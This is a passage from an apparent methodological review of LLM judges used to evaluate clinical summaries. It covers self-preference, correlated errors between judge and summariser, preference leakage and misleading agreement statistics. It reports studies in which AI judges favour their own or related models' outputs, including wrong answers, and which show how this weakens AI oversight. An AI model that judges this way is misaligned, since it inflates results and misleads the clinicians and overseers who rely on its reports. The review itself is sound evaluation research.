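| What happens | Main source of distortion | 3.1 Are the labels likely to be correct? | 3.4 Are they independent of the system under test? | 3.6 Did the labeller work without seeing its result? |
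|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians check a judge | Imperfect reference standard | Probably, if they read the whole record | Yes | Yes, if they rate before seeing the judge's scores |
| A model labels cases to test a detector | Correlated errors | Unclear until clinicians check the labels | Yes, unless one model does both jobs | Yes, if the prompt omits the detector's flags |
| A judge scores a summariser | Correlated errors if related, otherwise imperfect reference standard | Unclear until clinicians check the judge | Yes, unless one model does both jobs | Only the author's name can be hidden |
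| Clinicians edit a draft by the tested model | Review bias and strict incorporation | Depends on how much they reread | No | No |
| Clinicians edit a draft by another model | Correlated errors | Depends on how much they reread | Yes | Yes |
| The tested model sits on the jury | Strict incorporation for a detector, correlated errors for a summariser | Unclear until clinicians check the jury | No | Yes for a detector, if jurors vote separately; for a summariser, only the name can be hidden |
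| The judge has filtered the summaries | Strict incorporation | No | No | No |
| The judge's scores trained the summariser | Correlated errors | Unclear until clinicians check the judge | No | Only the author's name can be hidden |

A check against clinicians may still leave question 3.1 open. For MedHELM, 20 clinicians rated 56 of the outputs. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the jury's agreement with them was 0.47, slightly above the 0.43 between pairs of clinicians. For the 31 clinical notes, the jury scored 0.31 and the clinicians 0.46. "Unclear" is a fair answer for the notes because the 95% confidence intervals were wide (0 to 0.67 for the jury and 0.20 to 0.95 for the clinicians), so the jury could agree with clinicians hardly at all or as well as they agree with each other.

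If one model does two jobs in separate runs, answering "yes" to question 3.4 would give the Qwen demonstration the same rating for independence as an evaluation by an unrelated model. A strict reader might still object to a "no", because neither output is part of the other. Reviewers who answer "yes" should at least record the shared model when they judge the overall risk of bias.

### Why hiding the author's name is not enough

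Question 3.6 is hard to apply to summaries because nobody can judge a summary without reading it, whereas a cardiologist can diagnose a heart attack without seeing the troponin result under evaluation. Evaluators can hide only which model wrote the summary and any other judge's scores. Li and colleagues list such blinding as one of several ways to reduce a judge's preference for related models.

Hiding the name would solve the problem if the judge were favouring a brand. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*. Eight models, two from each of four developers, answered clinical questions submitted by practising US physicians, and each model then ranked all the answers to each question from best to worst. For every answer, the researchers compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank given by the other seven. Because both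 ranks are for the same answer, this comparison avoids mistaking good writing for favouritism.

The judges ranked the answers to 200 of the questions twice, once with the authors' names hidden and once with the names shown. The average judge placed its own answer 1.24 positions higher than the other judges did when names were hidden, and 1.15 positions higher when they were shown. Hiding the names therefore did not reduce self-preference, which was if anything slightly stronger. The instructions for the main ranking had even told the judges not to try to identify the authors.

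The judges ranked answers to questions, not summaries of records. Ansari and colleagues have not yet compared the rankings with physicians' views, so some of the judges may have been right to prefer their own answers. But the result is consistent with the limits of blinding, which only controls what is in the prompt. A model's tendency to skip a single mention of an allergy, or to favor a certain style of explanation, comes from its training and affects both its writing and its judging, whether or not the prompt names the author. Similarly, a dentist and an AI system that read the same X-ray can make the same mistakes even if neither sees the other's reading.

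Blinding remains worthwhile where information passes from the test to the labeller. It prevents a doctor from anchoring on a draft, or S from adopting T's flags. Blinding is also easier to verify for a model than for a panel of experts, because the prompt records everything the judge saw about the case. The jury in the study of inpatient diagnosis was not told which model had produced an answer or how the researchers had selected the cases. A reviewer could confidently answer "yes" to question 3.6 for that jury, but would still need to compare the jurors with the tested models to answer question 3.4.

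### Does it matter that the judge reads the record?

Someone could object that the comparison with medicine is misleading. A study that defines heart attacks by troponin cannot show that troponin was wrong, but a judge of clinical summaries can find errors by reading the patient's record. MedHELM's jury prompt for clinical notes, which Bedi and colleagues print in full, contains the conversation between doctor and patient, the note under test and a reference note to consult when needed. If the note gives the wrong dose, the evidence is in the prompt. On this view, a second model is more like a second pathologist looking at the same slide than like a test used to define the disease it is meant to detect.

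This argument against strict incorporation works. A judge that reads the record can contradict the summariser, even if both are the same model, so the summary alone does not determine what counts as an error. Not every evaluation by an LLM judge is therefore circular in the way that the "either" rule is. But the argument does not help with filtered summaries, because the judge has already read the record and approved them, or with a detector that votes on its own labels, because its vote counts however carefully the other jurors read.

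Giving the judge the patient record also doesn't prevent correlated errors. Two models may make the same mistake from the same record, just as two pathologists who trained under the same teacher may both misread an unusual slide. If the summariser confused a rising creatinine with a falling one because the note was badly laid out, a related judge will see the same layout and may make the same mistake. Both models may also accept an error in the record itself, such as an old medicine list that somebody copied forward. The judge is right to pass that summary if the target condition is "disagrees with the record", but both models have missed an error if the condition is "would mislead the next doctor".

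The jurors in the inpatient study had no access to the clinical narratives, so the objection doesn't apply to them.

Access to the record makes a judge fairer only if it helps the judge find the errors that it would have made itself. When specificity is equal, the false gap between the observed error rates of two equally good summarisers is their true error rate multiplied by the difference in the judge's sensitivity to their errors. At a true error rate of 10%, sensitivities of 80% to the unrelated model's errors and 50% to the other model's produce a gap of 3 percentage points. If careful reading of the record raised these sensitivities to 95% and 90%, the gap would shrink to half a point. If it raised only the first, to 95%, the gap would grow to 4.5 points.

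## Whether judges favour related models and share their errors

The judge's sensitivities in the hospital example, 80% for an unrelated model's errors and 50% for a related model's, are illustrative. To measure real ones, researchers would need to have doctors mark the serious errors in clinical summaries by several models, then count how many of each model's errors a given judge catches. So far, studies of summaries have mostly used news articles, and studies of medical text have mostly used answers to questions, which a model writes largely from what it learned in training rather than from a patient's record. Both kinds of study provide some evidence of how judges treat related models, but neither gives a sensitivity that a hospital could use.

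### Self-preference on news summaries

Much of the later work responds to an experiment by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, which also had summaries written by people. Each model then compared its own summary with one by another model or a person, both unlabelled, and chose the better one. The researchers asked every question twice, with the order swapped, and averaged the model's confidence, because the order affected the models' choices. GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25% of pairs, and Llama 2 in 89%.

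Their test for bias compares two models' confidence in their own summaries and needs no human ratings. Suppose GPT-4 has 70% confidence that its own summaries are better than GPT-3.5's. By the same standard, GPT-3.5 would have 30% confidence in its own, and the two figures would add up to 100%. For each pair of models the total was above 100%, so at least one of the two judges favoured its own summaries. The method can't show which one, or whose summaries were better. All three models favoured their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was written by a person.

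Panickssery and colleagues also asked whether the models preferred their own summaries because they could recognise them. GPT-4 picked out its own with 73.5% accuracy. After further training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so with over 90% accuracy. The models that were better at recognising their own summaries also preferred them more strongly. The researchers then labelled each summary with its author and swapped the labels. On one of the news collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary labelled as their own, but on the other the swap made no clear difference.

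A newer study, *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), found no such bias. GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, scored its own summaries of articles, and three other judges scored the same summaries. Its scores were within 1.5 points of the other judges' in all four versions of the experiment, and below theirs in three. However, only one model judged its own work, there were no human ratings, and the study could have missed a small effect. The competing summaries were also similar in length, which removes one possible source of favouritism. In Ansari and colleagues' study of medical answers, an answer twice as long ranked 1.3 places higher on average.

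Some judges seem to favour machine-written text in general. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, had nine small models choose between human and LLM summaries of about 100 words, in both orders. The judges rarely chose the human summary. They chose the LLM summary more often when it shared less wording with the human one, even if a model with only a billion parameters had written it. Nobody rated the summaries for quality, so the human ones may have been worse. But a hospital that used an LLM judge to compare its software's summaries with its doctors' would need to rule out this bias too, and choosing a judge from a different company would not be enough.

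### Medical answers and their authors

Ansari and colleagues provide the most detailed medical evidence. Across all 620 of their questions, the average judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher, in a list of eight, than the other seven judges did. The effect ranged from 0.32 positions for the smaller of two Qwen models to 2.22 and 2.94 for the two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Both Qwen models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, even though those answers came last overall. Removing the scoring criteria barely changed the average effect (1.26 positions, on 100 questions). In 200 simulated consultations, where the judges ranked whole conversations with a patient, the average effect was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions.

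A judge's scores and rankings can suggest opposite biases. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower out of five than the other judges did, yet it ranked them above 93.7% of the competing answers. It apparently scored all answers harshly, but other models' answers more harshly than its own. A hospital that looked only at the scores might conclude that Terra was biased against its own answers, and then use it to choose between products.

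Whether the bias extends to other models from the same company matters to a hospital deciding which judge to buy. Judges ranked answers from their own family 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average includes judges ranking their own answers, so it does not isolate how they rank a sibling model's answers. Their two averages still allow a rough calculation. If 1.27 gives equal weight to self-rankings and sibling rankings, a model ranks its own answers about 1.4 positions higher than the six judges from other families do, and its sibling ranks those answers about 1.2 positions higher. Replacing a judge with its sibling would then remove little of the bias.

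Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, directly measured whether judges favour related models. Their test set, MedQADE, has 3,800 exam-style questions in German, each a sentence with a gap. Five models filled the gaps, and nine models, including those five, marked the answers as correct or incorrect. For each answer, the researchers compared a judge's mark with the average mark from judges outside its family.

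Four of the five models passed their own answers more often than the outside judges did, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points. The exception, Qwen3-4B, passed its own 4.4 points less often. In five of the six pairings where a judge marked answers from another model in its family, it passed them more often than the outside judges did, by 4.0 to 11.5 points. In the sixth, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite passed Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers 6.2 points less often. Belonging to the same family is therefore a reason to suspect a judge of bias, but the bias can go either way.

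Philipp and colleagues compare different judges' marks for the same answer, so a model won't appear biased just because its answers are good. A lenient judge can still appear biased, because a judge that passed almost everything would pass its own answers more often than other judges would. Rankings avoid this problem, since a judge can't move every answer up. MedQADE also has labels from physicians, which could be used to count how many of each model's wrong answers each judge passed. That would be close to the sensitivity the hospital needs, but the bias analysis compares each judge only with the other judges.

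The MedQADE answers are a single word or short term, so they can differ little in style. If a judge accepts a wrong term because it would have filled the gap with the same one, the two models share an error, and "self-preference" is a misleading name for it.

### Specialists' rankings against the judges'

A judge's preference for its own answers is easier to interpret when specialists have assessed the same answers. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, collected such assessments for the 620 questions that Ansari and colleagues later reused. Physicians had asked OpenEvidence, a clinical AI service, these questions during one week in June 2026. OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 each answered them. Without knowing which systems had written the answers, 149 practising US physicians compared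 pairs of them in their own specialty. For each pair, they said which answer was better on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. The three general-purpose models judged the same pairs under the same conditions.

The physicians rated OpenEvidence highest and GPT-5.5 lowest on all five criteria. On accuracy, GPT-5.5's share of losses was 21 percentage points larger than its share of wins. As a judge, GPT-5.5 showed strong self-preference, particularly on accuracy and clinical utility. Feng and colleagues compared each judge's ranking of the four systems with the physicians' using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other:

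| Judge | Average correlation with physicians | Pairs in the physicians' order, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 |
| Jury of LLMs | −0.067 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 |

The last column converts the correlations to make them easier to read. Four systems form six pairs, so the five criteria give 30 pairs to put in order, and guessing would get about 15 right. This assumes that there were no ties and that the published figures are plain averages over the criteria.

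Self-preference can explain much, but not all, of GPT-5.5's result. A judge that agreed with the physicians about the order of the other systems but ranked itself first instead of last would reverse three of the six pairs, lowering the correlation from 1 to 0. GPT-5.5's correlation was −0.2, so it also disagreed with the physicians about the other systems. Combining LLMs into a jury didn't solve the problem, since the jury did worse than Gemini or Claude alone.

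The judges generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best, so a hospital that only wanted to choose the best system might have been satisfied with an LLM judge in this case. It couldn't have relied on the judge's ranking of the others.

These correlations are imprecise because, with four systems, one swapped pair on one criterion changes the average by 0.067. The physicians' agreement beyond chance was also modest, at 0.23 to 0.38 on four of the criteria and 0.09 on verifiability, where 1 would be perfect. Only 1.2% of the physicians contacted completed the survey. OpenEvidence supplied the questions and ran the survey, but Feng and colleagues, who were independent of the company, analysed the results. This conflict of interest reduces confidence in OpenEvidence's first place more than in GPT-5.5's position below Gemini and Claude.

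Answer length could also explain the disagreement. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, and every system won more often than it lost on accuracy when its answer was longer. The physicians may have wanted more detail than GPT-5.5 gives in its answers or rewards as a judge. The judge and the specialists would still differ systematically in that case, but over standards rather than facts. The results are also not direct evidence about summaries, because Feng and colleagues excluded summarisation requests from the questions.

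### Whether the judge's own answer is simply better

A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers, but the judges as a group also ranked Opus first by a wide margin. To separate merit from bias, researchers need labels that come from neither the judge nor the model under test. They can then look only at cases where those labels show that the judge's own answer is worse.

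*Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures self-preference as the difference between the score a judge gives its own answer and a "gold judgment" of that answer. This works if the gold judgments are accurate, but they came from a vote of three other LLMs, so the method assumes that those models do not share the judge's errors. A hospital that uses LLM judges as the reference standard for clinical summaries can run into the same problem.

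Tests with checkable answers avoid this problem. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models on maths problems, factual multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. They looked at the cases where exactly one of the two answers was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B, the most accurate judge, chose its own answer to a maths problem in these cases, that answer was correct 97% of the time, so most of its self-preference was justified.

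But when Qwen2.5-72B's own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer over the other model's correct one in 86% of the maths comparisons and 73% of the factual ones. Larger models tended to do this more than smaller ones, though they gave fewer wrong answers. Because a strong model is seldom wrong, it can be right about nearly everything it approves as a judge and still miss most of the errors it would have made itself. A hospital that wants to find errors needs to know about these misses. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they wrote out long reasoning before giving a verdict.

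In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) added another control. A judge that chooses its own wrong answer may be bad at that question, and might choose any model's wrong answer. So they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's and measured how much the judge's preference changed. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this control. Most of it was poor judgement on hard questions, regardless of who had written the answer.

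Their tests included the two news collections that Panickssery and colleagues used. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less support than they gave other models' inferior summaries, the opposite of self-preference. This weakens the original result considerably, although GPT-5 judged which summaries were inferior and people checked only a small sample. Some real self-preference remained in other tests. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers about 20 points more support than it gave other models' wrong answers on both maths and factual questions, but this estimate rests on 20 maths questions and 50 factual ones.

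A judge can distort the hospital's error rates without favouring related models. Suppose it overlooks errors whenever a note has a confusing layout, no matter who wrote the summary. A summariser built on the same model will make many of its errors on those notes, while an unrelated one will make more of its errors on notes that the judge reads correctly. The judge will then miss more of the related summariser's errors. Roytburg and colleagues compare wrong answers to the same question, so their control removes this effect by design. That suits a study of whether a judge favours its own work, but it leaves out part of what would distort the hospital's error rates.

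In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had judges score selections that models had made instead of text, so there was no writing style to recognise or prefer. When the source was hidden, self-preference disappeared. Judges scored their own selections slightly lower than others', even after the study controlled for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges. Among selections of equal quality, labelling one as the judge's own raised its score and labelling one as another's lowered it, even when the label was false.

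Ansari and colleagues found that showing the authors' names slightly reduced self-preference, so the effect of labels is not consistent. The two studies' results may differ because one used product names as labels and the other used "self" or "other". The contrast between the studies when the source was hidden suggests that a model's preference for its own medical answers comes from something in their wording or content.

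### Models that make the same mistakes

A judge that does not favour related models can still inflate their results if it makes the same mistakes they do. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models share errors on multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In a second set, with 349 models and more answer options, the rates were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. Pairs of accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

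They then used some of the models as answer keys for the rest, which is very close to using LLM gold labels. Each key made models weaker than itself look more accurate than they were, especially those from the same company. It made stronger models look less accurate, because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

An invented example shows why the direction changes. The key is right on 800 of 1,000 questions, and whenever it and another model are both wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time:

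| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 540 | 760 |
| Only the key right | 260 | 40 |
| Only the model right | 60 | 140 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 84 | 36 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 56 | 24 |
| True accuracy | 60.0% | 90.0% |
| Accuracy according to the key | 62.4% | 79.6% |

The weaker model gains 84 points for mistakes it shares with the key and loses 60 for correct answers where the key is wrong. If the model and the key agreed on only a third of the items both got wrong, the model would gain about 47 points and its measured accuracy would fall to 58.7%, below its true accuracy. The stronger model loses far more than it gains. A hospital that keeps an old, cheap judge while summarisers improve could therefore underrate the best ones.

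Kim and colleagues tested whether a judge's own answers could serve as a key. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested judges that read another model's free-text answer and decide whether it is right. They first needed a measure of how similar two models are. Raw agreement won't do, because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on about 81% of questions. Their measure subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy:

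$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

It is 0 for models that agree no more than chance would produce and rises towards 1 as they make more of the same mistakes. (The full version also uses the probability that each model gives to every answer option.)

Goel and colleagues had nine LLM judges assess 39 models on 8,707 difficult questions. All nine gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them. The researchers controlled for accuracy, because accurate models resemble accurate judges and also deserve higher scores. The correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Choosing a judge from another company is therefore a sensible precaution, but the hospital would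 still have to check how similar the two models' errors are.

Shared errors also limit the accuracy of a jury of models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

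Results from multiple-choice tests don't transfer directly to labels such as "serious error" and "no serious error". With only two labels, models that are both wrong about a summary always agree, so the useful measure is how often they are wrong about the same summaries. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a medical example from HealthBench, a set of health questions with written criteria for grading the answers. A cheap automatic judge made 92 errors, and three LLM judges repeated them in 55.8% of their verdicts on these cases, compared with 27.5% expected if the errors were independent. On the 12 errors where the cheap judge was most confident, the LLMs repeated its mistake in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with an expected 10.

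If a hospital had asked those LLMs to check the cheap judge's work, they would have confirmed most of the judge's mistakes and nearly all of its most confident ones. The judge under test and its reference erred on the same cases about twice as often as they would have if their errors were independent. This is the pattern that matters for gold labels, although HealthBench consists of answers, not summaries.

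### Judges without a reference answer

A judge with no reference answer has to rely on what it learned in training. In the study by Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, to be correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and Llama-3.1-70B got 51%. The judge ranked the two models in the wrong order and probably overrated both, though it is uncertain by how much because the question format changed.

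*Do Before You Judge* (2025) likewise found judges better at identifying correct answers than incorrect ones. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges, and 60% to 65% of the errors made by the three best came from accepting wrong answers. That share would be higher on a test with more wrong answers, even if the judges were no worse.

Judges without a reference can also be too strict. In one experiment in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge that saw a question and an answer but no source material flagged 54% of the correct answers. It flagged only 20% when it saw the answer without the question, and 15% when it had the relevant knowledge. The question probably prompted the judge to produce its own answer, which it then used as the reference. *Do Before You Judge* describes the same problem in judges that are confident in a wrong answer. This mechanism explains both kinds of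 error, because a judge that uses its own wrong answer as the reference will accept the same mistake from a related model and reject a correct answer from an unrelated one.

Giving judges a reference answer makes them less lenient, but it can make them too strict. In 624 verdicts reported in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges with reference answers wrongly accepted 5 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the reference was incomplete. Similarly, if a reference summary omits an allergy, a judge could reject a summary that correctly includes it.

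Giving the judge source material helps more. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* includes a test in which the judge checks answers against the passages they should be based on. Of these general tests, it is the closest to checking a summary against a patient's record. The judge found 61% of the errors without the passage, 92% with the correct passage and 76% with an unrelated passage, but with the unrelated passage its false alarms also rose by 69%. The judge had a short text to search, however, and clinical notes with a median length of 3,000 words may be harder to search. The test also does not show whether the improvement is as large for errors that the judge itself tends to make.

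### Ties that come from training

As with the AI dental coach, a judge can be related to the system it scores through training data alone. *Preference Leakage* (2025) examines what happens when developers train a "student" model on text written by an LLM and then evaluate the student with a related judge. The judge may be the same model that wrote the training text, a model from the same family, or a model linked to it because one was trained from the other. The study found that judges favoured their related students across several models and test sets, and that this bias was harder to detect than other known biases in LLM judges. A hospital may never learn which model wrote the training data for its summariser, even though it can easily find out which company sells it.

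Training a summariser directly on the judge's scores could have a similar effect. For example, if the judge gives confident summaries higher scores, the summariser might learn to leave out that a diagnosis is still uncertain, and scoring new summaries with the same judge would not reveal the omission.

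## How LLM judges are validated against clinicians

A hospital can't tell from an LLM judge's scores which errors the judge misses. Finding those errors requires labels from people who have read the same records and summaries, and researchers usually ask clinicians to provide the labels. The judge is then the index test, and the clinicians' labels are the reference standard.

Validation against clinicians can mislead a hospital if the clinicians saw the judge's verdicts first, or if developers tuned the judge's prompt on the labels used to test it. Even a sound study provides little evidence of how well the judge will assess a hospital's own summariser if the judge is related to that summariser but was unrelated to the summarisers in the study.

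### Scoring whole summaries

Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, tested LLM judges on the Wisconsin group's summaries. The records came from UW Health, a hospital system in Wisconsin and Illinois, and dated from March to December 2023. GPT-4o, Mixtral 8×7B and Llama 3 8B wrote 200 summaries of them. (The 779 that Liao and Chen mention probably counts individual ratings, since several physicians rated the same summary.)

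Seven physicians had already scored the summaries with the PDSQI-9, the instrument introduced in *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025). They rated eight attributes from 1 to 5 (cited, accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible, succinct and synthesised) and answered a ninth, yes-or-no item on stigmatising language. "Accurate" is meant to capture hallucinations and "thorough" to capture omissions. The LLM judges worked from the same material as the physicians, including the intended reader's specialty. The researchers used 160 summaries for development and kept 40 for testing. For each score, they compared the physicians' median with the median of seven runs of the judge.

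They measured agreement with an *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC), which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The best judge, o3-mini with five graded examples in its prompt, reached 0.818 (95% confidence interval 0.772–0.854). GPT-4o reached 0.730 without examples, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B reached only 0.332. On a second task, scoring 31 lists of patients' medical problems from another hospital's records, o3-mini reached 0.710.

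The physicians' ICC with each other was 0.867, so the best judge seems to have come close to them. But the two figures probably aren't comparable. This version of the ICC estimates the reliability of an average over *k* sets of scores, and it rises with *k*:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

Here *r* is the ICC for a single set of scores. The judge's ICC of 0.818 compares two sets, the physicians' medians and the judge's scores, so *k* = 2 and *r* is 0.69. If the physicians' ICC of 0.867 is for the average of all seven physicians, *r* is 0.48. The judge's higher *r* doesn't make it better than a physician, because a median of seven scores is steadier than one person's score and easier to match.

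This ICC is also unaffected by a constant difference between the judge's scores and the physicians'. A judge that scored every summary exactly one point higher than the physicians did would have a perfect ICC. o3-mini's scores typically matched the physicians' or were one point higher. If a hospital rejected summaries that scored below 4 for accuracy, a judge this lenient would pass some that physicians had scored 3.

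Croxford and colleagues also checked for self-preference, using GPT-4o and Mixtral 8×22B as the judges. The two judges' ICCs with the physicians did not differ significantly on summaries from any of the three models. However, if GPT-4o added a point to every score it gave its own summaries, its ICC on those summaries would stay the same. GPT-4o scored its own summaries at least a point lower than Mixtral did on 55% of the attributes, but Mixtral was lenient in general, so this doesn't rule out self-preference. A better check would be whether GPT-4o's scores exceeded the physicians' by more on its own summaries than on the other models' summaries.

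None of these results measures the judge's sensitivity for serious errors, and 40 summaries are too few to estimate it well. Even if ten of the 40 had a serious error and the judge caught eight, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from 44% to 97%.

### Checking one statement at a time

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) used labels that fit a two-by-two table more easily. The researchers used two hospital courses for each of 100 patients in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records. A doctor wrote the original, and Llama 3.1 70B generated the other. The researchers split these texts into 13,290 statements, which were either whole sentences or short claims containing a single fact. For each statement, the VeriFact system retrieves up to 50 relevant facts from the patient's record. Llama 3.1 70B then classifies the statement as supported,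 not supported or not addressed by those facts.

Three clinicians from a group of 25 labelled each statement. The labelling took 1,618 hours. The majority label became the reference standard, and other physicians settled the 478 statements that had no majority. The table gives the results for the summaries Llama wrote. The last column is an estimate based on the clinicians' agreement with each other.

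| Type of statement | VeriFact and the majority label | Two clinicians with each other | One clinician and the majority label (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short claims | 88.8% | 88.5% | about 94% |
| Whole sentences | 92.7% | 84.7% | about 92% |

Chung and colleagues compare the 92.7% with the 88.5% and suggest that VeriFact is better than the average clinician at checking facts. But the two figures come from different types of statement. The first also measures agreement with a majority label, which is easier to reach than the agreement between individual clinicians measured by the second. If three clinicians are unanimous on 83% of the short claims and split two to one on the other 17%, any two of them agree on 83% plus a third of 17%, or about 89%, which is close to the observed figure. But each of them agrees with the majority on 83% plus two thirds of 17%, or about 94%. By that standard,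 VeriFact does worse than the average clinician on short claims and about equally well on sentences.

Incorporation inflates the 94%, since each clinician's vote helps decide the majority. A fairer test would leave out one clinician at a time and compare both that clinician and VeriFact with the other clinicians' labels.

Clinicians agreed far less about errors than about correct statements. On statements that at least one clinician marked "not supported", agreement was only 31% to 34%. When three people split two to one, only one of the three pairs agrees, so agreement would be about 33% if the clinicians had split on every such statement. The reference standard is therefore least reliable for the statements that matter most in a search for errors.

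Llama both wrote the summaries and judged them. Clinicians supplied the gold labels, so any mistake that Llama made and then overlooked counts against VeriFact. Using one model for both tasks would be a serious problem if its verdicts were the gold labels. The study can't show, however, whether Llama would judge another model's summaries better. Agreement was lower for the doctors' texts (79% for short claims, even with the two negative labels merged), but those texts contained information that wasn't in the available records.

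VeriFact can't detect omissions because it only checks what a summary includes. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* reports that a jury of LLMs can replicate physicians' judgements about whether particular facts are present in a summary. But someone still has to decide which facts a summary should include.

### High agreement when errors are rare

Most statements in a clinical summary are correct. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%, based on clinicians' checks of 12,999 sentences in LLM-written clinical notes. When errors are this rare, a judge can agree with clinicians almost all the time without finding any of them.

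Suppose 20 of 1,000 statements are wrong and the clinicians label all of them correctly. A judge that passes everything agrees with the clinicians on 980 statements, or 98%. A second judge finds 16 of the 20 errors but wrongly flags 49 correct statements:

| | Errors found, out of 20 | False alarms, out of 980 | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that passes everything | 0 | 0 | 98.0% | 0 | 0.98 |
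| Judge that finds most errors | 16 | 49 | 94.7% | 0.36 | 0.94 |

The useless judge has the higher agreement. Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, ranks the two judges correctly. Gwet's AC1 calculates chance agreement differently to stay stable when one label is rare, but the useless judge scores higher on it. However, kappa depends on prevalence. If half of the statements were wrong, the second judge's kappa would be 0.75 with the same sensitivity (80%) and specificity (95%). Researchers can avoid both problems by reporting sensitivity and specificity separately.

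Chung and colleagues do report them for each label, and their results include a real example. One of the best versions of VeriFact never labeled a whole sentence in Llama's summaries "not addressed", so its sensitivity for that label was zero, although it may have flagged some of the unaddressed sentences as "not supported".

Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, found the same conflict between agreement and sensitivity. They tested six open models on German texts from University Hospital Essen. In one task, the judges looked for errors in letters that explained cancer specialists' recommendations to patients. Their sensitivity for major and critical errors ranged from 13% to 90%, depending on the model and the prompt. The judge that found 90% had the lowest AC1, 0.52 compared with a median of about 0.84,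 because it also raised many false alarms. A hospital that chose a judge by AC1 would therefore have rejected the most sensitive one.

Prevalence also depends on whether researchers count sentences or summaries. If 1.47% of sentences contain a hallucination and the errors are independent, about 36% of 30-sentence summaries contain at least one. A judge that passed every summary would then agree with clinicians 64% of the time. But errors probably cluster in difficult cases, so fewer summaries would contain one, and many of the errors would be minor.

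### Replacing a panel with a judge

Pakull and colleagues also looked at what would have changed if the hospital had used a judge instead of its experts. For each type of task, they used one of the judges that had agreed best with the experts. On the scored summaries, the judge chose a different category from the panel in 57% of cases. When comparing two discharge summaries, it preferred a different one from the experts in 42% of cases (27–58%). In the patient letters, it missed 10% of the major and critical errors (5–18%).

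The 57% is less serious than it sounds, because it includes differences of only one point and a single expert would also have differed from the panel at times. But the differences followed a pattern. On summaries of radiology, pathology and surgery reports, the judge's scores for accuracy and succinctness were mostly too high, while its scores for thoroughness were more often too low than too high. A hospital that relied on these scores might ask its supplier for longer summaries when it needed more accurate ones.

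The experts preferred the doctor's discharge summary in 84.6% of comparisons and the LLM's in 7.4%, whereas the judge preferred the LLM's in 33.7%. Self-preference can't be the main explanation for this difference, because Qwen3-235B wrote the LLM summaries and other judges favoured them more than Qwen3-235B did. This test used only 35 pairs of summaries.

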